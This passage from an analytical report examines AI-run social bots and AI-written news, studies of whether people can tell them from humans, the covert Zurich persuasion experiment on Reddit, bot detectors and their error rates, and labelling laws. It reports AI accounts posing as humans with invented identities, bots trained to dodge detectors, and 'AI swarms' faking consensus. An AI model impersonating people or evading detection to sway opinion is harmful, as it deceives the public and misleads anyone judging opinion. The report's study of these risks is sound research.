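Here $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split equally between two topics has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is roughly the change when the second topic in a two-topic article grows from 8 or 9 percent of the text to 16 or 17 percent. The result held for every number of topics tested, from 4 to 48.

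Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, but the increase in this measure shows only that single articles touched on more topics on average. The measure is the mixture of topics within each article, averaged over all articles. A site that published one article on each of 28 topics, with no overlap, would score 0, as would a site that published 28 articles about guns. The change in sources is better evidence that the site as a whole broadened its coverage, since Fox News reports on far more subjects than The Gateway Pundit does.

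A second test checked which topics gained. For each article, software scored its confidence from 0 to 1 that a statement such as "The text mentions guns" was true.

| Topic | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

These shifts are large, but they come from comparing only two months. Because Hamas attacked Israel on October 7 and war reporting mentions guns, the researchers controlled for how much each article discussed Israel and Ukraine. Coverage of guns and crime still rose considerably. That adjustment does not account for the mass shooting in Lewiston, Maine, on October 25, which American news covered heavily for days. A site that copied Fox News by hand would also have published more about guns that month.

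More direct evidence of AI's role comes from the model's notes, some of which were accidentally left in the published text. Some contain importance scores for source articles, with reasons. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75, as did one about a threat to police officers, although the notes included a caveat that the second might have no global implications. The operators presumably used these scores to choose what to publish, in which case the model helped to set the site's agenda. Wack and colleagues think a broader mix of topics may have been meant to make the site look realistic, but they could not rule out that the change was accidental.

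The extra volume did not make the articles less convincing. In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, readers of articles about Ukraine from before and after the switch agreed with them to a similar degree and found the site equally credible.

### Bots that do not hide

Grok answers under its own name when somebody tags it in a conversation on X, so people decide where it appears and what it discusses. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 of these conversations, with about 1.1 million tweets, from March to early October 2025. Using a topic model, they identified 1,112 topics, and the ten largest included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, relations between Turks and Kurds, vaccine safety and racial disparities. In private chats with AI models, people more often ask for technical help or creative writing.

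Users often asked Grok for a verdict. One asked which of three Nigerian politicians was the most competent and credible choice for president, and Grok narrowly favored Peter Obi. Some users asked about stories that were still developing. After a shooting at a Toronto pub, with the suspect still at large, one asked how easily a criminal in Ontario could get an illegal gun. Another user, discussing sealed records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, asked which judges had refused to release them and who had appointed those judges. Grok supplied the names, but by asking who appointed the judges, the user had already made party the attribute that mattered, which is second-level agenda setting.

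The data cannot show what share of conversations on X involve Grok, because the researchers collected at most 300 conversations from each six-hour period, and about half as many in July and early August. Searching for Grok's replies may also have overrepresented busy or controversial discussions.

Migliarini and colleagues report that Grok's posts attract less response than people's do. They compared posts within the same conversation and left out the post that started it:

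$$\log(y + 1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + u + e$$

In this equation, $y$ is the number of likes or replies, $G$ is 1 for a post by Grok and 0 for a post by a person, $u$ accounts for the popularity of the conversation, and $e$ is the remaining error. For likes, $\beta_1$ was −0.087. Since $\exp(-0.087) - 1 = -0.083$, Grok's posts received an estimated 8.3 percent fewer likes than people's posts. For replies, $\beta_1$ was −0.470, or an estimated 37.5 percent fewer.

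The data collection method could explain the gap in replies. It started with a reply by Grok and worked backward to the posts that led to it. In the simplest case, a person posts something, a second person asks Grok about it, and Grok answers. The question then has at least one reply, Grok's own, while Grok's answer may have none. With one reply against none, the formula gives log 1 − log 2 = −0.69, or 50 percent fewer replies for Grok, even if no human reader preferred the question. The gap in likes does not have this problem, but it is small.

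Weibo's CommentRobot comments on people's posts without being asked. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) summarizes a study of more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. Posts that received a comment from the bot got 23 percent more comments and 11 percent more likes. Much of the extra conversation was between people rather than with the bot. The people who wrote the posts did not become more active on Weibo afterward.

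The bot did not choose posts at random and tended to favor less active users, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of its comments with the effect of its choices. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that change how likely the bot is to comment but have no other influence on a post's popularity. They also ran a randomized online experiment with 348 active Weibo users. Comments that were relevant and included social cues drew the most response.

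The study measured attention to posts, not topics, but it gives some idea of what would happen if a bot commented on only one subject. Suppose each of the town's 1,000 weekly posts normally gets 10 comments, and 100 of the posts are about fares. If a bot raised the comments on every fares post by 23 percent, fares would account for 1,230 of 10,230 comments, or 12 percent instead of 10. That distortion is much smaller than the one caused by the 500 extra reposts in the earlier example, but real people might write most of the new comments.

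### Slant that nobody chose

An operator may want nothing more than lively accounts and still distort a debate, because accounts that run on the same model are likely to share its habits. Suppose that fares deserve 10 percent of the town's conversation. Residents differ greatly in how much they talk about fares, but if their differences are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large group. The average error of $n$ writers is

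$$\text{average error} = b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}$$

where $b$ is the error they all share and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are their individual errors. If the individual errors have a typical size of 20 percentage points, their average for 300 writers has a typical size of 20 ÷ √300, or about 1.2 points. With no shared error, 300 residents would give fares close to 10 percent. If a model finds fares a little too newsworthy, and $b$ is 5 points, 300 accounts running on it would give fares close to 15 percent. More accounts would only bring the average closer to 15, which makes this a systematic bias.

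The shared error can come from the model itself. DC Weekly's scores show how a model's judgment of importance can enter editorial decisions, but they don't measure the model's judgment alone, because the operators may have given it instructions about what to value.

Operators can also amplify topics unintentionally through their instructions. Many of the Clemson network's posts were replies about football, hockey and baseball, probably to make the accounts look real. The operators had no evident interest in hockey, but their posts still added to the conversation about it. DC Weekly's articles about guns and crime may have had a similar effect, if the operators only wanted the site to look like a newspaper.

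A third source is the material that a model looks up before it answers. Grok's reply about illegal guns in Ontario drew partly on posts on X, so whoever posts most about a subject may influence what Grok tells other people about it. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, audited ten leading AI tools for false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites. The tools repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. The audit covered claims already known to come from Pravda, so this figure does not apply to ordinary questions. It also does not separate claims learned in training from claims found online. Still, an operator with no interest in Russia could spread such claims by using one of these tools to run accounts.

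Nobody seems to have measured how much of the slant shared by accounts in a real network comes from their language model. Researchers could use the Clemson network to test this, because its operators switched models in June 2024 and kept the accounts running. They could compare the accounts' replies to similar posts before and after the switch. They would have to allow for any new instructions that came with the new model, and for the presidential debate late that month, around which the network's output rose sharply.

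## Can people or software still tell bots from people?

People often cannot tell from a single post or short chat whether the writer is a person or a language model, and they also mistake many real people for bots. Software also does poorly with a single post, but it does better with an account's whole history, and better still when it can compare many accounts. Laws and labels meant to make bots identify themselves mostly affect operators who had no reason to hide.

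### Short chats

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 284 people in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Some were psychology students and the rest were recruited online. In each round, a judge held two five-minute chats side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

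| System | Instructions | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a given persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play a given persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4.5 did half as well without it. The result therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and a bot operator controls the instructions.

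The judges were wrong in 73 percent of the games. If they had seen no difference between the bot and the person, they would have been wrong about half the time, so they did notice a difference but misinterpreted it. Most of them made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Judges did best when they wrote something strange to test the reaction, though few tried it. People who used chatbots often were not consistently better at spotting one.

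Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models learn from far less Finnish text than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 people put questions of their own to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers summarize such results with an identification ratio, which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 at chance:

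$$\frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{undecided}} = \frac{17 - 16}{36} = 0.03$$

They had decided beforehand that the model would pass if the ratio did not differ significantly from zero. That standard is easy to meet with only 36 judges. Given the spread in the verdicts, the margin of error is about 0.33 either way, so the true ratio could be as high as 0.36, meaning that roughly two in three judges were right.

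Judges relied on language in 58 of 178 exchanges, usually on colloquial wording, and in those exchanges they were wrong much more often than right (a ratio of −0.35). They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models. Half of the judges still began with language. Typos and slang were a fair sign of a human author when chatbots wrote formally, and people seem to still rely on them.

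### Threads and feeds

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell discussions between Reddit users from discussions written by a language model. Under real Reddit posts, 203 people saw two discussions of equal length, one of each kind, and had to pick the human one. They were right 61 percent of the time overall, 66 percent against GPT-4o and 56 percent against Llama 3, an older model that anyone can download and run. The models were given short instructions and no personas.

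The researchers consider this a pass because the models fooled people more than 30 percent of the time, a threshold that many attribute to Turing. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure comes from a prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000 and was never the test's pass mark. A stricter standard is whether people do better than chance, and in 2025 they still did, slightly. Longer threads did not clearly help. People did best with eight comments and were close to guessing with sixteen, perhaps because they got tired.

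In a smaller experiment, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and then judged whether the others were human. People sometimes mistook the models for humans.

All these participants knew that machines were present, and most were comparing a machine directly with a person. People scrolling through social media have neither advantage. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the experiment closest to a real feed, which used an imitation social network. Over five days, 86 active participants shared the site with 80 bots that promoted four positions, such as the safety of genetically modified food. A learning program that had practiced avoiding an automatic detector ran the bots. Each evening the participants listed the accounts they suspected,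 and they were not told whether they were right.

The participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots. Their reports were more reliable when several of them agreed. Of the accounts that drew one report, 47 percent were bots, and of the seven accounts that drew four reports, six were. Participants got no better at spotting bots after the second day. They were mostly young male crowd workers with university degrees, so the study's comparisons by age and education, some of which rest on as few as 14 people, are weak evidence.

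### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView to test people who did not know they were in an experiment. The Reddit community has almost four million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A member who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained for analysis after the team dropped those that had since been deleted. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's past posts. In the third, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned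 deltas. A researcher read each comment before it was posted. The three versions earned deltas for 17, 18 and 9 percent of their comments, respectively, compared with 3 percent for people's comments.

The gap in persuasion is large, but it compares a comment chosen from 16 drafts with whatever a member happened to write. The same summary's claim that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments is more relevant here, but it is limited evidence that they couldn't tell. Nobody asked them, and the community's rules tell members not to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, so a suspicious reader had a reason to keep quiet. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a news report, says that Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without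 telling the owners. The filters may have reacted to something other than the writing, such as how new the accounts were.

The moderators made the experiment public on April 26, 2025, and most of the anger was about the invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The team had also used a model to guess users' characteristics, and had falsely told it that those users had given informed consent.

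The researchers apologized for breaking the community's ban on AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Critics replied that deceiving people without their consent is not low-risk, among them the information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* such advice is not binding. Afterward the university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication because it judged the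 risks to be minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that they had also stopped using the data. Others still use it, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes 1,532 of the comments.

The researchers were right that a warning would have changed what they were measuring, but that didn't mean they had to keep the study secret from the moderators. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they readily help researchers who approach them first, and a community could agree in advance to a test without being told when it would happen. The moderators might well have refused, but that was a poor reason not to ask them.

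### Taking people for bots

People also mistake humans for machines. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier test in which each participant talked to a single partner, either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, ELIZA 22 percent of the time, and actual humans only 67 percent of the time.

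Outside the laboratory, people seem to err in the same direction. Texty's Ukrainian article *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none", 2026) summarizes a 2023 study from Indiana University. Participants overestimated how common bots were and how well they could recognize them. They also thought other people were more easily influenced by bots than they were themselves.

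Politics affects whom people suspect, a tendency that researchers call political bot bias. In an experiment with 656 people, *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2021), Republicans were more likely to take conservative bots for people, while Democrats were more likely to take conservative people for bots. Both groups thus leaned toward what suited them. The 2021 profiles were Twitter accounts from before language models, and conservative ones were harder for everyone to classify, so the asymmetry between the parties may say more about those profiles than about the voters. (La Gatta and colleagues cite this line of research twice and give its direction differently each time, once as blindness to bots that agree with us and once as blindness to bots that don't. The first fits the experiment.)

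A reader who decides that an opponent is a bot can ignore the opponent's argument. Unsupported claims about bots can also spread. In the fall of 2026, many people shared the claim that Russian bots had fallen silent after Ukrainian strikes on data centers. The supposed proof was a chart with no source. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Texty that the story appealed partly because it confirmed people's comforting belief that their political opponents are not real. In the bus-fares town, a councillor who dismisses 100 sincere complaints as automated misjudges the residents just as badly as one who mistakes 500 automated reposts for sincere ones.

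### Accounts, texts and groups

Software can look for bots in three ways, and each one needs different data.

The oldest approach examines one account at a time. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) explains that Botometer, the detector used in the COVID-19 study, learned from accounts that people had labeled as bots or humans. Its results depend on those labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced researchers cannot easily classify accounts that fall between the two. Some of the features Botometer used were based on English words, so it also produced a separate score without them for accounts in other languages.

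A second method, used by detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT, is to measure how closely a passage's word choices match those a language model would make. People's choices are less predictable on average, but the difference is slight, and a twenty-word post provides little evidence of it. These detectors also cannot identify bots that repost what people wrote, which were the usual kind in the COVID-19 data.

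The third method searches for groups of accounts that act together, for example by posting the same text or becoming active at the same moments. Yang and colleagues explain that the members of a coordinated group may each look genuine when inspected alone. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* reports very similar patterns in campaigns on several continents. (Astroturfing means passing off an organized campaign as a grassroots one.) The paper's explanation is that hired posters don't care about the cause, so they put little effort into giving each account its own character.

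That explanation may hold less well for language-model bots, which do not get bored. But operators still want their accounts to push the same thing in the same period, and that is hard to hide from anyone who can see all the accounts. Comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation, since a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. It also cannot distinguish automated accounts from enthusiastic people, such as the fans who repost Nick Fuentes within minutes.

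Detectors trained on labeled accounts have trouble with bots unlike those in their training data. La Gatta and colleagues ran several on the imitation network. A detector that labeled every account a bot got one of the best scores, and the others agreed with the human participants about as often as expected by chance. Retraining the detectors on labeled accounts from the same site raised their scores sharply. A detector based on a Llama model went from 0.48 to 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bots found with the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The participants' pooled reports scored 0.58, and combining reports with software gave the best score. Retraining requires labeled examples, however, and nobody has those for a campaign that hasn't been discovered.

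### Why most flagged accounts can be people

Suppose a network has one million accounts, 5 percent of which are bots, and a detector catches 80 percent of the bots but wrongly flags 5 percent of the people.

- Bots flagged: 50,000 × 0.80 = 40,000
- People flagged: 950,000 × 0.05 = 47,500
- Bots among flagged accounts: 40,000 ÷ 87,500 ≈ 46 percent

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to people, even though the detector is right about 95 percent of people and 80 percent of bots. There are nineteen people for every bot, so a small error rate among people produces more flags than a high success rate among bots. The same detector looks excellent or useless depending on where one points it:

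| Bots among all accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 94% |

The mix of bots and people in the last row is close to that in many test collections. With a stricter threshold, a larger share of flags would be right. If the detector caught only 60 percent of bots but flagged just 1 percent of people, 76 percent of its flags would be right, though it would miss 20,000 bots instead of 10,000.

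These errors also distort what researchers conclude about topics. If bots devoted 20 percent of their posts to fares, people devoted 10 percent, and everyone posted equally often, fares would make up 14.6 percent of posts from accounts the detector calls bots (0.46 × 20 + 0.54 × 10). They would make up 10.1 percent of posts from accounts it calls people, which include the missed bots. The measured gap would be 4.5 points, while the real gap is 10. Random mistakes like these make bots look more like people than they are. The mistakes in real studies are probably not random, because people who post constantly get flagged more often than others, and those people may have unusual interests.

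The total number of bots is easier to estimate than their identity. If $f$ is the share of accounts flagged, $s$ the share of bots that the detector catches and $q$ the share of people it wrongly flags, the true share of bots is

$$p = \frac{f - q}{s - q} = \frac{0.0875 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.05$$

So a researcher who knows the two error rates can recover the 5 percent exactly, without knowing which of the 87,500 flagged accounts are bots. But the estimate is sensitive to $q$. If the detector flags 8 percent of people and the researcher believes it flags 5 percent, an actual bot share of 1 percent will look like 5 percent.

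### Critics of bot research and the loss of X data

Two critiques from 2022 and 2023 used problems like these to question the whole field. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil called it "fundamentally flawed" in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. Hays and colleagues showed that very simple rules could separate bots from people in several standard test collections. A detector can therefore score well by learning how researchers assembled a collection, then fail on accounts from elsewhere.

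Cresci, Yang and colleagues replied to both critiques in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), and a journal published the revised article in September 2025. They object that Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector on a small set of public figures, whose accounts are often run by media teams, and changed their criteria for a bot during the study. Against Hays and colleagues, they argue that it is unfair to compare a rule made for one collection with a detector meant for all of them. They add that bots from one operator naturally resemble one another, so no collection of bots can be free of such quirks. They also point out that earlier authors, including themselves, had published many warnings about detectors.

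The reply's objection to the sweeping conclusions is fair, but it acknowledges that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", that no detector finds every type of bot, and that researchers should check a sample of the flagged accounts by hand. Its strongest evidence is that platforms sometimes removed accounts after researchers identified them, or independently removed the same ones. This shows that detectors find some real bots, which Gallwitz and Kreil could accept while still questioning how many of the other flagged accounts are people. Two of the reply's six authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, also worked on Botometer, so they were defending their own tool.

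Much of the argument over bot detection is now about the past, because platforms have restricted researchers' access to data. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Botometer, which had handled over a quarter of a million requests a day in 2018, could no longer collect the posts it needed to score an account. It now offers only scores based on data gathered before mid-2023, so researchers cannot use it to examine the language-model bots that came later. Reddit also restricted access, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give vetted researchers data, but Cresci and colleagues describe the application process as opaque and strict.

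They also think bot operators were hardly affected, because operators can run accounts without official data access. If so, this weakens Singh's study of the US Congress, which assumed that the failure of Twitter's data service in late 2022 had disabled many bots.

### Weak signals in bulk

A text detector that is almost useless on one post can still be informative about a thousand. Suppose that AI-written posts score slightly higher than people's, by 0.3 times the typical spread between posts, and that we set the threshold halfway. Averaging over $n$ posts by the same account divides the random spread by $\sqrt{n}$, so the share of accounts that end up on the wrong side is

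$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.3\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. For one post the error is 44 percent, barely better than guessing. For 25 posts it is 23 percent and for 100 posts 7 percent.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that works on this principle. It scores every post by an account with two text detectors, then uses the average, the spread, the extremes and the share of high scores, along with other information about the account. The arithmetic overstates the benefit of scoring more posts for some accounts. Some people always write in a way that resembles a language model, because they write formally or learned the language at school, and others routinely have a chatbot edit their posts. Their scores are consistently too high, so adding posts increases the software's confidence in a wrong result.

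Bulk methods can also estimate how much AI text a site contains. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares comments in communities where people ask factual questions with comments elsewhere on Reddit, before and after ChatGPT appeared. In 223,775 comments from 149 communities, machine-like writing did not increase faster in the factual communities, and by one detector it fell by 5.7 percent relative to the others. But that detector could reliably recognize comments from only one model, GPT-4o, so it might have missed an operator using a different model. Software can still separate some AI text from human text in bulk if someone has calibrated it for the right model and text length.

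*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) searches for campaigns instead of accounts. Grimme mixed messages written by a GPT model into real social media posts and tested several detectors. The best was RoBERTa, a language model that can be trained to classify texts. Grimme then added up its classifications over time, by user and by topic. A single suspicious post about a pandemic treaty means little, but forty in one afternoon from accounts that rarely mention health would form a pattern. The method recovered the campaigns that Grimme had planted. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, as well as coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

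The planted campaigns are a proper test because Grimme knew which posts were artificial, although a detector trained on one family of models may do worse with others. Nobody knows which of the election posts were artificial. More people used chatbots to polish their writing in 2024, which would also have raised the count, and ordinary voters could have written a cluster of polished posts after a televised debate. Still, adding up evidence by topic suits the study of amplification better than sorting accounts does, because a researcher who wants to know whether something artificial is pushing bus fares up the agenda does not need to decide whether each of the 300 accounts involved is a bot.

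### Asking bots to identify themselves

Because detection is uncertain, governments and platforms could require bots to be labelled. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets such rules. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images and sound in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility.

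Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, except for the marking of generated content by systems that were already on the market. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of those systems until February 2027, but a provisional deal between negotiators for the Parliament and the member states in May 2026 shortened this to December 2, 2026. Companies that violate the article risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

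The article covers only some social bots. A scripted bot that reposts anything containing "fares" probably isn't an AI system under the Act, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Machine-readable marks are also hard to preserve when someone copies a short text. A European fine poses little threat to the operators of a covert network outside Europe.

California's law is older and narrower. Since July 2019, it has banned using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law covers only accounts whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so cyborg accounts can escape it, and it does not require platforms to find offenders. The bots in the bus-fares example can also escape it if they aim to influence the council and no election is involved.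 Both laws were written for people who communicate directly with a machine, but amplification often affects people who never do.

Platforms' own bot labels depend mostly on the honesty of account owners. X lets the owner of an automated account attach a label that names the person responsible, and Reddit's [App] tag marks automated accounts that Reddit has accepted. These labels help readers recognize bots such as headline feeds and weather accounts. They might make unlabeled bots slightly harder to spot, if readers come to assume that any account without a label is human.

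Since November 2025 X has also shown the country or region where it believes an account is based. Users quickly found that some popular accounts posing as American patriots appeared to be run from other continents. The display doesn't depend on the owner's honesty, but X warned that travel and services that disguise a connection can make the location wrong. It also doesn't show whether a person or software runs the account.

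Proof-of-personhood schemes are the most far-reaching approach, because they require people to prove they are human instead of trying to detect bots. A trusted body checks that somebody is a real person who has not registered before, then issues a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the person can show a website that the credential is valid without revealing their name, and two websites cannot tell that they are dealing with the same person. The best-known scheme is World, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which checks people by scanning their irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data.

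How much anonymity users lose depends on the design. A platform that requires a passport scan can link each opinion to a name, which would silence people who have good reason to use a pseudonym, such as a whistleblower or someone hiding from a violent partner. Cryptographic versions avoid most of this, but users must trust whoever issues the credentials, and anyone without the right document or device is shut out. A credential proves only that a person exists. Its holder can sell it or let software write every post, as the verified citizens in cyborg propaganda do. Such schemes could still limit how many accounts an operator runs. To run 300 accounts about bus fares, an operator would need 300 people willing to lend their credentials, which costs far more than 300 email addresses.

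### Indistinguishable to whom

Whether bots can be told from people depends on who is looking and how much they read. A councillor who reads one reply about the fares cannot tell a well-instructed language-model bot from a person. Reading more carefully may not help, because the cues people trust most lead them to the wrong answer. The same councillor would do slightly better with a whole thread, at least against the models of 2024.

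A moderator can judge an account more easily from a thousand posts than from one, and software does better if it knows which model wrote them. But where bots are rare, most of the accounts that software flags may still be people, so a flag can justify little more than a closer look. With a large sample of posts, researchers may be able to estimate fairly well how many bots there are, or notice that one topic is attracting far too many posts of the same kind, even if they can't confidently identify any individual bot.

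Platforms and AI companies are best placed to detect bots, because platforms see sign-in details and AI companies see what operators ask their models to write. Even they miss some, as the 13 Zurich accounts that escaped Reddit's filters suggest. Platforms also have a commercial reason to prefer low bot estimates, because they sell advertising based on their human users. When Twitter (now X) told investors that under 5 percent of its daily users were fake or spam accounts, outsiders could collect tweets and dispute the figure. Since 2023, few outsiders have had the data to do so.

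## How could undetected bots bias public opinion, and does the evidence bear this out?

Undetected bots can badly mislead anyone who judges public opinion from posts, and reading more posts does not correct the error. It is much less certain that this misleading impression changes what the public thinks. Computer simulations suggest that a few bots could silence or convert many people, but the results depend on how the modelers assume people react. In experiments, AI systems have changed people's minds in long conversations but have had little effect when they only mentioned a subject in passing.

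### The argument step by step

Duan and colleagues ended their study of the COVID-19 debate with a warning that bots would become harder to tell from people, and they left open whether bots bias the way journalists read public opinion. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, go much further. They describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that work together, adapt to people's reactions and create a false appearance of agreement. The combined argument has five steps:

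1. Bots post more than people do about certain topics, or on one side of a dispute.
2. Nobody can reliably filter out their posts.
3. Journalists, platforms and citizens read the resulting mixture as public opinion.
4. They act on it, so reporters write stories, platforms promote topics, and citizens speak up or keep quiet.
5. News coverage and people's beliefs move toward what the bots posted.

Harm does not require all five. A councillor who mistakes a feed full of undetected bots for residents' opinions will misjudge the town even if no resident changes their mind. Bots can change what residents believe only if residents respond to the feed.

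Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms mainly where platforms' recommendation systems, advertising and moderation reward coordinated messages from unclear sources. They think the harms will be smaller if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets.

### How large the bias could be

Suppose bots write a share $b$ of the posts about a proposal. A share $p$ of people's posts support it, and so does a share $q$ of the bots' posts. Someone who reads everything will see support of

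$$(1 - b)p + bq$$

which differs from people's real support by

$$\text{bias} = b(q - p)$$

In the COVID-19 data, bots wrote about 22.5 percent of the tweets. Suppose they wrote the same share of posts about a town's plan to raise bus fares, and that every bot supports the rise but only 40 percent of people's posts do. Support would then appear to be 53.5 percent (0.775 × 0.40 + 0.225 × 1 = 0.535), even though most posts by people oppose the rise.

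If moderators delete 80 percent of the bots' posts and no others, bots write about 5.5 percent of the remaining posts (45 of every 820), and the bias falls from 13.5 points to about 3.3.

Collecting more posts does not correct the error, as with the 500 reposts in the earlier example. A random sample of a million posts would put support between 53.4 and 53.6 percent, which is still about 13.5 points too high.

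By the same formula, the bias is smaller when bots' posts are more evenly split. If 60 percent of them supported the fare rise and 40 percent opposed it, the bias would be 4.5 points. In the COVID-19 data, the largest gap that Duan and colleagues reported between bots' and people's attention to a topic was 2.2 percentage points, for Blaming China. Bots posted 22.5 percent of the tweets, so they raised that topic's share of the whole conversation by only about half a point. Mistakes in classifying accounts probably made the measured gap too small, but a gap five times as large would still have added only about 2.5 points.

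But these figures are averages over three months and the whole collection. If bots concentrate on one hashtag, or on the replies to one reporter, their posts can make up most of what a particular reader sees.

Posts would be a poor guide to public opinion even without bots, because some people post much more than others. If 25 percent of residents support the fare rise but post twice as often as opponents, they write 50 ÷ (50 + 75), or 40 percent, of the posts by people. This 15-point error is slightly larger than the one the bots add in the example above, and removing every bot would not correct it. Bot operators, however, can choose the direction and timing of the error their bots cause.

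### Synthetic consensus

When many people independently reach the same view, their agreement is evidence that there is something to it. If they copied one another, or one person wrote all their posts, it is much weaker evidence. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent opinions that $n$ related ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}$$

Here $r$ is the average correlation between two opinions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. A thousand opinions with an average correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten, independent opinions. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed $1/r$, which is ten here.

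A single operator can produce a correlation of about this size. Suppose one operator controls 300 of 1,000 accounts, which always agree, while the other 700 belong to residents who make up their own minds. The average correlation across all pairs of accounts is then about 0.09, and the 1,000 accounts are only as informative as about 11 independent ones, because the operator's opinion has as much weight in the average as those of 300 residents. A reader who knew which 300 accounts belonged together could count them as one and would have 701 independent opinions.

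Schroeder and colleagues call the false appearance of agreement "synthetic consensus". They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, and adapt to reactions as they happen. The agents need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could place the same message in communities that otherwise have little in common. In the town, it might argue for higher fares in a gardening group, a parents' forum and a football club's page, in each group's own style. A resident who belongs to two of them would think two separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

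The known networks were cruder than this. The accounts that Linvill and Warren studied in 2024, for example, did not reply when people answered them. The psychological part of the argument is also uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence, but cite no experiment for this.

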